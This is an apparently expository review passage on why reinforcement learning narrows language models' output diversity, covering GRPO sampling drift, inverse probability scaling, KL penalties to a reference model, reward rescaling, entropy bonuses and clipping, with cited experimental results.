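*Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) studies a simple algorithm that learns from experience, in which one component estimates the value of actions and another updates the policy. The algorithm has no entropy bonus and no forced exploration. Let π* be the policy that divides its probability evenly among the optimal actions in every situation. With high probability, KL(π*‖π) stays below ln k + 1/(1 − γ)² throughout training, where π is the learned policy, k the number of actions and γ the discount factor. The divergence would be infinite if π gave an optimal action zero probability, so no optimal action can disappear completely. But with four actions and a discount factor of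 0.9, the bound is about 101 nats, which is loose enough to allow severe narrowing. The proof also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, which is not true of a language model.

Sinha and colleagues limit their theorem to cases where the objective remains expected return. An entropy bonus changes the objective, so the optimal policy gives options with equal reward equal probability. A KL penalty to a reference model also changes the optimal policy.

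An entropy bonus may apply to the steps towards an outcome rather than to the outcomes. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early in training, but ended up going to the first almost 100% of the time. If all 42 paths had stayed equally likely, it would have gone there 83% of the time. The difference in the number of paths therefore explains why the policy favoured the first destination, but not why it almost entirely stopped going to the second.

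### Chance in small groups

In practice, a training algorithm estimates the gradient from a small number of sampled answers. The update does not directly raise the probability of an answer that was not sampled, however good that answer is.

Take four correct solutions that are equally likely. Among eight correct samples, the chance that each solution appears exactly twice is only 3.8%. In nearly every group, then, some solution turns up more often than its share, and if the group also contains a wrong answer, GRPO reinforces that solution more than the others. The next group comes from the changed policy, and no difference in reward pushes the probabilities back towards an even split. (If every answer in the group is correct, all the advantages are zero and GRPO makes no change.)

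Lochab and colleagues tested this with a small softmax policy in which three of the possible outputs were correct. When the policy started from equal probabilities, GRPO amplified whichever correct output the early samples favoured, and the policy collapsed onto it. They compare the process to Pólya's urn, where someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The urn is a good model of how early luck compounds, but not of complete collapse, because an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball is equally likely to end up with any proportion of red.

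Training can still recover a moderately rare solution. With K = 8 samples per prompt, a solution with a probability of 0.01 appears in about one group in 13, and the update from that group can raise its probability. A solution with a probability of one in a million is lost for practical purposes. Lochab and colleagues also call the loss of a solution irreversible once its probability is far below 1/K, which is too strong for moderately rare solutions.

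Earlier work had shown that chance can fix a policy on a worse action. Policy-gradient algorithms usually subtract a number called a baseline from the reward before each update. The usual purpose is to reduce the variance of the gradient estimates, and the expected gradient stays the same. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, show that the baseline also changes how the policy responds to the actions it happens to sample. If the baseline is lower than every reward, each action becomes more likely whenever the policy samples it, which they call committal behaviour.

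In one experiment, Chung and colleagues tested a sampled natural-gradient algorithm on two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1. Choosing the zero-reward action therefore produced a signal of 0 − (−1) = +1, which made that action more likely next time. They ran the algorithm 100 times at each of three learning rates. It settled on the zero-reward action in 5% of runs at the lowest rate, 14% at the middle rate and 22% at the highest.

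Variance does not explain this. In a second problem, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues shifted the minimum-variance baseline up and down by 0.5, which gives two baselines with equal variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action. Some runs with the lower baseline got stuck on the action worth 0.7, as did some with the minimum-variance baseline.

These algorithms are sampled versions of the natural gradient, which preserves ties when it is exact. Mei and colleagues explain the difference with a thought experiment in which the policy happens to draw the same action at every update. Under the ordinary softmax gradient, the probability of all the other actions shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The chance of never drawing another action is a product like (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/4)…, which is zero, so the policy will eventually try something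 else. If the probability shrank like 1/t², the product would be 1/2, and the policy could repeat one action forever. Under the sampled natural gradient, the probability shrinks exponentially, and Mei and colleagues prove that this algorithm has a positive chance of repeating any one of the actions forever, including the worst.

The analysis assumes a single best action and rewards without noise, but the feedback between drawing an action and reinforcing it can occur even when all actions earn the same reward. The analysis also proves that, for a broad class of algorithms without outside information about which action is best, convergence faster than 1/t comes with some chance of never reaching the optimum.

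A better baseline can prevent the worst of these failures. According to *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), subtracting the policy's own expected reward is enough for the sampled natural gradient to converge to an optimal policy. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group, which estimates the same quantity. But one correct answer can still displace another, since both score above average whenever the group contains a mistake. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) notes that training may commit to one optimal action at the expense of another, which makes it harder to prove how fast such algorithms converge.

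### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, r_i/p_i, and treating the p_i in the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient. They call this inverse probability scaling (IPS). It cancels the factor p_i in the earlier equations, and the log-ratio then changes as follows:

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = (r_i − r_j) − (p_i − p_j)R

R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. For two equally rewarded outcomes, the first bracket is zero and the second always raises the probability of the rarer one relative to the other. In the three-answer example, R is 2, and the log-ratio of the first correct answer's probability to the second's falls at a rate of 0.4 instead of rising at 0.04. The policy moves towards a probability of 0.5 for each correct answer and 0 for the wrong one.

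The update is the same as gradient ascent on Σ r_i log p_i, which falls without limit as the probability of any rewarded outcome approaches zero. At the optimum, each outcome has a probability proportional to its reward, r_i/R. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is an even split over the correct answers. With graded rewards, the average reward can be far below the maximum. If one outcome is worth 1 and a hundred others are worth 0.1 each, the best outcome gets a probability of only 9% and the average reward is 0.18.

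A language model's probability for an outcome is usually unknown, because many different texts can express the same solution. The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates it from the sampled group:

1. Sample G answers to the prompt.
2. Identify the outcome and reward of each answer.
3. Compute each outcome's share of the group.
4. Divide each answer's reward by that share, or by a minimum value ε if the share is smaller.
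5. Run the usual GRPO update with the scaled rewards.

For a group of ten that matches the example exactly, the calculation is:

| | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| GRPO advantage per sample | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Total over samples | 2.5 | 1.5 | −4 |
| Reward after scaling | 2 | 3.33 | 0 |
| IPS-GRPO advantage per sample | 0 | 1.15 | −1.73 |
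| Total over samples | 0 | 3.46 | −3.46 |

Sinha and colleagues first tested IPS-GRPO on grids with several equally good high-reward regions. On the two-dimensional grid, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while IPS-GRPO covered all four. The distance from the reward-proportional target was 0.028 with GRPO and 0.003 with IPS-GRPO. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

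HypoSpace is a benchmark of problems where several hypotheses fit the same observations and a program can list them all. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open language model, on three of its tasks and measured the share of valid hypotheses that the model recovered:

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a causal graph | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstruct a 3D structure from its top view | 31.6% | 90.0% |
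| Find a Boolean expression | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large and averaged over five random seeds, but each task had at most 50 training problems. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it can't show whether the model stopped producing some hypotheses during GRPO training or never produced them. Recovery on the causal task also varied widely with the settings, from 17.6% to 43.9% over fifteen combinations of G and ε, and the headline figure is the highest of these. With groups of four, IPS-GRPO did barely better than GRPO.

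In the third test, a chemical language model searched for molecules that were predicted to bind to a SARS-CoV-2 protein and that chemists could synthesize. Within 10,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 distinct molecules scoring above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method. Above 0.85, the counts were 1,580 and 418. When only certain chemical reactions were allowed and the budget was 5,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 molecules above 0.80 and REINVENT found one. But the experiment didn't include plain GRPO, so some of the gain may come from replacing REINVENT's learning rule rather than from the scaling. If nearly every molecule in a group is different, they all have about the same share of the group, and the scaling makes little difference.

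IPS-GRPO's main weakness is that it can amplify rare errors. Suppose that 63 of 64 answers contain the same correct solution, and the last is a wrong answer that a faulty checker accepts. Plain GRPO would change nothing, because all 64 rewards are equal. IPS-GRPO gives the wrong answer an advantage of +7.9 and each correct one −0.13. The minimum value ε doesn't help. Setting it to 0.2 cuts the wrong answer's scaled reward from 64 to 5, but GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which also shrinks, so the advantages stay the same. A rare correct solution would get the same boost, so the method is only as reliable as the checker. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from small groups are noisy when there are many possible outcomes, and that preserving diversity can preserve bad outcomes if the reward doesn't penalize them enough.

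Lochab and colleagues propose a more conservative alternative, UCPO, which keeps the total advantage that GRPO assigns to the correct answers but shifts part of it towards the correct answers that the model considers improbable. When the checker accepts every answer in a group, that total is zero and UCPO changes nothing, so the single error in the example above would receive no advantage. On five mathematics benchmarks, UCPO raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points over GRPO for three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest model's average single-attempt accuracy fell from 41.8% to 39.7%, while the other two models' accuracy hardly changed.

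## What a KL penalty to a reference model preserves

Expected reward has no term for variety, but many developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y is a whole answer to one prompt, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence is in nats. The penalty also helps keep a model's text fluent and limits how far the model can exploit errors in the reward.

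### The best policy under the penalty

Both terms are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log { π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] }

The expression in square brackets is a list of positive weights. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With this definition, J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

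Suppose a reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.45. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policies are:

| β | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00004 |

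The probabilities of the correct answers stay at a ratio of ten to one whatever β is. PCMD, the chance that two sampled correct answers differ, is 0.17 in every row. The optimum preserves however much or little variety the reference model has among equally good answers.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the general rule for any two answers:

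π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp[(r₁ − r₂)/β]

A reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds against another by about 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. If the reference model makes one correct answer ten times as likely as another, and the rarer one has this advantage, the common answer is still ahead by 3.7 to one at β = 0.1, but the rare one is ahead by 2,200 to one at β = 0.01. They are equally likely only at β = 0.1/ln 10, or about 0.043. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this kind of prediction in a simulation where the formula put the crossover at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

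Such concentration is mode collapse if the 0.1 difference in reward comes from a reward model's slight bias towards one style, because a small β then makes the policy produce that style almost every time. If the difference reflects real quality, the policy is right to favour the better answer.

### A guarantee that rules out very little

Since exp(r/β) is never zero, every answer possible under the reference model keeps some probability at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this as a formal result and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

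In theory, a KL penalty keeps every answer the reference model can give possible, but some may become too unlikely to ever be sampled. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers changes their odds by a factor of about 10⁴³, so nobody will ever sample the less favoured one. The guarantee also adds little because a softmax policy never gives any option a probability of exactly zero, even without a penalty.

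### Reverse and forward KL

The penalty above is a reverse KL divergence because the trained policy comes first. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), puts the reference model first. The usual intuition is that reverse KL makes a policy concentrate on one mode, while forward KL makes it cover all of them.

The intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, such as a single bell curve to data with two humps. Reverse KL heavily penalizes putting probability where there are no data, so the best curve sits on one hump. Forward KL heavily penalizes giving too little probability to regions with data, so the best curve stretches over both humps and the gap between them. GX-Chen and colleagues reproduced this result, but when they repeated the fit with a distribution that could take any shape, both directions of KL recovered both humps.

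Their second objection is specific to reinforcement learning. Maximizing reward with a reverse-KL penalty amounts to minimizing KL(π‖π*), and whether π* has one mode or several depends on the rewards, the reference model and β. Changing the penalty to forward KL changes the target as well. The best policy becomes

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Two answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio, so the forward penalty doesn't help the rarer one either. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, in general, the gradient of this objective isn't the gradient of a forward KL divergence towards any fixed target. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), concludes that under common settings both directions tend to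 concentrate the target on a single high-reward region.

They are right that the old intuition doesn't apply here, but the direction of the KL penalty can still make a large difference. Take two answers, each with a reference probability of 0.5, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, at β = 0.01. The reverse-KL optimum makes the better answer about 22,000 times as likely as the other. By the formula above, the forward-KL optimum makes it only about 20 times as likely, which leaves the other answer a probability of nearly 5%, enough for it to appear regularly in training samples.

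### Rescaling rewards

If the target has the wrong shape, one remedy is to change the rewards until it has the right one. GX-Chen and colleagues call their version mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). In each batch, the program finds the answers whose reward is at least a threshold τ, and picks as an anchor z the one that is most probable under the reference model. Every answer above the threshold then gets the reward

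r̄(y) = r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. In the earlier example, the common correct answer is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the rarer correct answer gets a reward of 1 + 0.1 × ln 10, or about 1.23, and the increase exactly cancels its ten-to-one disadvantage. Under a reverse-KL penalty, the optimal policy gives all answers above the threshold equal probability.

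MARA doesn't need a measure of how different two answers are. But it equalizes the probabilities of texts rather than solutions, so a solution that the model can word in more ways will still be more common. It also gives the largest bonuses to the texts to which the reference model assigns the lowest probability, so if a faulty checker accepts a strange text, MARA increases that text's reward because it is unlikely.

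GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on open-ended chat prompts with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, and scored the test answers with a different reward model from the one used in training:

| | Test reward | Functionally distinct answers | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
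| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version's lead over GRPO on that measure could be due to chance. Embedding diversity fell in all three trained models.

In two drug-discovery tasks, adding MARA to REINVENT, the reinforcement learning method for molecules from the previous section, produced 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules on average. The number of clusters of structurally different molecules, a broader measure, didn't clearly improve. In one task it fell from 67 to 59.

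The clearest result comes from a much simpler task, in which Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and got a reward of 1 for either. Across several values of β, all but one run with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only 1 or only 2. Many runs with MARA produced both about equally often.

The ordinary runs collapsed further than the theory predicts. When 1 and 2 earn equal rewards, the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference model. The reference model favoured 1, and most but not all of the collapsed runs settled on 1. A run that produces only 2s has moved away from the optimum, so the optimal distribution can't fully explain the collapse.

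### Why training misses the optimum

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses the case where every reward is 0 or 1. Without a penalty, infinitely many policies are optimal, because any split of probability among the correct answers has an expected reward of 1. With the KL penalty, the optimum approaches one of these policies as β approaches zero. This policy is the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In the running example, those probabilities become 0.91 and 0.09.

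For any policy q that is always correct,

KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖filtered model) + log(1/A)

where A is the reference model's accuracy. The filtered model is therefore the closest fully correct policy to the reference model. But β must stay above zero. At exactly zero the objective is indifferent again.

But a small β makes this preference very weak. In the example, the filtered model has a KL divergence of 0.598 from the reference model, and a policy that always gives the first correct answer has 0.693. At β = 0.001, dropping the second solution increases the penalty by 0.001 × 0.095, or about 0.0001 of reward. The narrower policy scores higher if dropping that solution prevents more than about one mistake in 10,000 answers.

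Dymetman argues that this trade is likely, because a language model can easily learn to repeat one correct answer but may be unable to represent the filtered model. He illustrated this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. Of the 27 possible sequences, the 9 whose first and last tokens match are correct. The policy's choice of last token could depend only on the middle one, so it couldn't reproduce the filtered model. He computed every gradient exactly, so the results don't depend on sampling luck. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on three sequences, (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (2,2,2). At β = 0.1, it put 97% on (0,0,0) alone.

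The limits of the policy, which Dymetman blames, explain only part of this. A fully accurate policy of this kind can produce at most three different sequences, one for each middle token, which accounts for the drop from nine sequences to three but not the drop from three to one. The policy could have kept all three with perfect accuracy, and keeping them in their reference proportions would have given a smaller KL penalty than producing (0,0,0) alone. Gradient ascent must have led the policy to that single sequence through the kind of drift described in the previous section.

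Another of Dymetman's results supports this reading. A less restricted policy, which could represent the filtered model exactly, also collapsed when he trained it from the base model with a small β. It collapsed much less when he started training from the solution for a moderate β.

When two outputs have equal rewards, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the ratio of their probabilities in the reference model, for any positive β. Sinha and colleagues write that the penalty merely opposes the collapse pressure of expected return and needs careful tuning. That is wrong about this optimum but a fair description of training, where a weak penalty may not pull the policy back soon enough.

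### Other divergences in practice

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a different divergence preserves more. Before training, its method samples eight answers to each problem and sets aside the problems that the model nearly always solves. Training on these problems minimizes either a forward KL divergence or a Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence from the initial model, computed on stored correct answers. Training on the remaining problems maximizes reward with no penalty.

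They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on one benchmark, Bird, and also tested it on another, Spider. "Greedy" is the accuracy of a single answer built from the most likely token at each step. All figures are percentages:

| | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
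| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

Forward KL did no better than reverse KL at pass@16 on Bird, but it did better on Spider, which wasn't used in training. All four trained models had a lower pass@16 than the original model. With 0/1 rewards, an exact KL-regularized optimum never lowers the chance of a correct answer on the training problems, so it couldn't have caused the drop on those problems.

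In mathematics, Li and colleagues averaged pass@k over seven benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.4 | 55.1 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 67.7 | 51.8 |
| Reverse KL | 68.0 | 49.6 |
| Forward KL | 70.4 | 54.4 |
| JS | 70.7 | 54.2 |

They also measured variety directly, using a model prepared to write database queries in five recognizable styles. After GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, the model wrote most of its answers in one style. Forward KL preserved considerably more of the styles.

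These results don't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, because the new methods also apply the divergence to different problems and use stored answers. Li and colleagues note that minimizing forward KL on such answers is equivalent to maximizing their likelihood. This amounts to continued supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier successes. That may matter more than the choice of divergence, because a stored answer keeps contributing to training even if the policy has stopped producing it. When Li and colleagues used all the problems for both parts of the JS method, pass@16 rose to 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4% and 71.8%.

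### The penalty as programmers implement it

The reverse-KL baseline raises a further question, because a penalty that looks like reverse KL in a formula may not act like it in code. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so programs estimate the divergence from sampled answers. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimators. With ρ = π_ref/π for each sampled token, K1 is −log ρ and K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ. Both have the correct average value. A programmer can subtract either one from the reward or add it to the loss that the program differentiates:

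| Estimator | Where it goes | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | correct | stable |
| K1 | loss | zero | unstable |
| K3 | reward | wrong | collapsed |
| K3 | loss | wrong | stable |

K1 in the loss has no average effect at any β and only adds noise, because the average of ∇log π over the policy's own samples is always zero. GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, where the gradient at each token is proportional to ρ∇log π. Averaging this over the policy's samples gives the gradient of a forward KL divergence for the next token. But the text before that token still comes from the current policy, so if the policy no longer writes the opening words of a solution, the penalty doesn't preserve the rest of it.

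Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, and the models trained with the correct gradient did better both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. Li and colleagues describe their reverse-KL penalty as part of the loss, so their baseline may not have tested true reverse KL.

### Dropping the penalty

Some recent recipes for training reasoning models, such as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, set β to zero. Dymetman reports the argument that the penalty is unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning. It can limit what a model learns. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, that is enough for near-perfect accuracy, but if it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the best policy still solves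 it only 2% of the time.

Without the penalty, what training preserves depends on where it starts, how it proceeds and when it stops. Under the exact natural-gradient update from the previous section, stopping early has the same effect as a penalty. Each update multiplies every probability by exp(ηr), so n updates from the reference model give exactly the KL-regularized optimum for β = 1/(nη). In ordinary training on sampled answers, stopping early is not guaranteed to have this effect.

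Removing the reverse-KL penalty had mixed effects in Li and colleagues' experiments. It lowered pass@16 on Bird from 71.8% to 67.7% but left pass@16 on Spider unchanged at 80.6%. Training on database queries lowered average pass@k on mathematics problems from 60.4% to 48.5% with the penalty and to 52.4% without it.

The penalty can be useful even where it does little for variety. Shah and colleagues found that KL regularization can add stability to asynchronous training, in which a model learns from answers that older versions of itself produced.

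## Entropy during training, and what entropy bonuses and clipping do

A KL penalty keeps whatever variety the reference model had. An entropy bonus rewards variety directly:

J(π) = E_π[r(a)] + α H(π)

Here α sets the strength of the bonus and H is in nats. With n options, H(π) equals log n − KL(π‖uniform), so the bonus acts like a KL penalty whose reference model gives every option the same probability. The best policy is therefore

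π*(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Options with equal rewards get equal probabilities, wherever training started. For four options with rewards of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0, the optimum depends on α as follows:

| α | Each option worth 1 | Option worth 0.9 | Option worth 0 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.00002 | 0.98 |
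| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.00002 | 0 | 1.00 |

The policy keeps choosing bad options if α is too high and stops choosing options that are nearly as good as the best one if α is too low. A low α may also make the bonus too weak to offset the drift and sampling luck that concentrate a policy in practice. A high α does more harm when there are more options. Suppose one token earns a reward of 1 and 50,000 others earn nothing. The best policy picks the useful token 99.99% of the time at α = 0.05, but only 31% of the time at α = 0.1.

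### From policy gradients to soft actor-critic

A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm from 2016, adds the entropy of the policy at each state it visits to the training objective. Maximum-entropy methods such as soft actor-critic (2018) make entropy part of the return:

J(π) = E[Σ (r_t + α H(π(·|s_t)))]

The policy is then also rewarded for reaching situations where it will have several good options. The optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), where Q is the expected reward after the action plus the expected future entropy bonuses. Soft actor-critic trains one part of the system to estimate Q and another to match this distribution. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the entropy bonuses used for language models back to these two algorithms.

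### Why entropy falls

For a softmax policy, a small change Δz in the logits changes the entropy by approximately

ΔH ≈ − Σ p_i (log p_i + H) Δz_i = − Cov(log p, Δz)

The two forms are equal because the average of log p is −H. Raising a token's logit lowers the entropy if the token's probability is above exp(−H) and increases it if the probability is below exp(−H).

Under exact gradient ascent, Δz_i is η p_i a_i, where η is the learning rate and a_i the advantage. Take three possible next tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first two lead to correct answers worth 1 and the third to a wrong answer worth 0. The entropy is 0.80 nats, so the dividing line is at a probability of 0.45:

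| Token | Probability | Advantage | Effect on entropy, in units of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, correct | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.022 |
| Second, correct | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.003 |
| Third, wrong | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.014 |

In total, the entropy falls by 0.032, partly because the policy learns to avoid a mistake and partly because the more likely correct token gains probability relative to the other correct token. If the first token were wrong and the other two were correct, the entropy would rise by 0.099.

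*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts updates into the same four cases. Rewarding a likely token or penalizing an unlikely one lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalizing a likely one raises it. Entropy collapses when the decreases keep outweighing the increases. This is common because a policy mostly samples tokens that are already likely, and training reinforces them whenever the answer is correct.

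The covariance formula is central to *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains the steady fall in entropy, and that it matched the measured changes in entropy. Hao and colleagues dispute this match. When they estimated the covariance from a batch of sampled tokens, its rank correlation with the true entropy change was only 0.04 to 0.08 for three models, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own estimate, which treats each context separately.

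In a later test, Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, used the formula to predict whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints and were right in 42 of 44 cases. They computed the covariance over the whole vocabulary and used the logit changes that had actually occurred. Their result therefore supports the approximation, but it doesn't show that a training program can identify from a sample which tokens are about to reduce the entropy.

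### Entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to the relation between entropy and test performance R:

R = −a exp(H) + b

On this curve, performance rises linearly as exp(H), the effective number of next tokens, falls towards 1, and it reaches a ceiling of b − a at H = 0. Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families without a KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. They conclude that a policy gains performance by losing entropy and stops improving when it has no entropy left.

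The curve describes runs without entropy control. Entropy and performance both change during training, so a close fit can't show that one causes the other. If a and b were fixed, keeping entropy high would make performance worse. Cui and colleagues' remedies keep entropy high and improve performance, so they must change the curve.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model can improve about as much without losing its entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, with an adaptive bonus that held its entropy near the level before training. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and ended above that of a run whose entropy collapsed. Across five mathematics benchmarks the difference was small, at 45.4% against 45.0%.

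### An entropy term in the loss

The simplest intervention is an entropy bonus, which adds αH, averaged over tokens, to the training objective. The right α is hard to find. In Jin and colleagues' runs, 0.001 slowed the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy rise continuously later in training. When Xu and colleagues used 0.01, entropy surged after about 400 updates and answers became much longer.

Jin and colleagues' experiment uses an adaptive bonus, whose coefficient α changes during training. If entropy is below a target, the program applies the bonus and increases α for the next update. If entropy is above the target, the program switches the bonus off and lowers α. *Arbitrary Entropy Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the bonus with an extra policy-gradient term on answers sampled at an adjusted temperature. Entropy then oscillates around a level the developer chooses.

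### Clipping

PPO and GRPO sample a batch of answers and often make several updates from it. To limit how far the policy moves from the one that produced the batch, they compare each token's new probability with its old one, w = π/π_old, and maximize

min(w A, clip(w, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A)

where A is the token's advantage. When A is positive, the token stops contributing to the gradient once w exceeds 1 + ε_high. When A is negative, it stops once w falls below 1 − ε_low.

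The clipping limits ε_low and ε_high are both usually 0.2. A rewarded token with a probability of 0.01 then stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.012, but a token that starts at 0.9 can't reach its limit of 1.08 because no probability exceeds 1. The upper limit therefore mostly blocks updates that make unlikely tokens more likely, which are the updates that raise entropy. DAPO's "clip-higher" rule raises ε_high to 0.28 but leaves ε_low at 0.2. If a token reached the upper limit in ten batches in a row, its probability could grow about 12-fold instead of 6-fold.

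The lower limit has the opposite effect and raises entropy, because it stops training from making unlikely tokens even less likely. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves both effects for random rewards, under certain conditions. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are good, so clipping can change a policy's entropy even when there is nothing to learn.

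Jin and colleagues compared several settings. Accuracy and pass@64 are percentages, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Setting | Final entropy, in nats | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| Both limits 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| ε_high = 0.28 (clip-higher) | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| ε_low = 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| ε_low = 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
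| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |

All the trained settings except the last made four updates per batch. Clip-higher left the model with 30 times the entropy of the default setting and raised pass@64, but accuracy was one point lower. The last setting, with one update per batch, raised pass@64 slightly more. Clipping never takes effect in that setting because w is still 1 when the program computes the gradient.

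The variety of the training problems also matters. With one update per batch, Jin and colleagues trained on 616 similar problems instead of about 17,000. Final entropy was 0.024 with the smaller set, compared with 0.118 with the larger one, and pass@64 was 69.6% compared with 74.4%, while accuracy was a point higher.

### Limits on high-covariance tokens

Cui and colleagues' two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, act on the few tokens expected to reduce entropy most. Each sampled token's score is the product of two differences: its log-probability minus the batch average, and its advantage minus the batch average. The score is high for likely tokens in good answers and for unlikely tokens in bad ones. Clip-Cov removes some of the high-scoring tokens from the update. KL-Cov keeps them but penalizes the policy for changing their probabilities. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies KL-Cov to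 0.02% of tokens.

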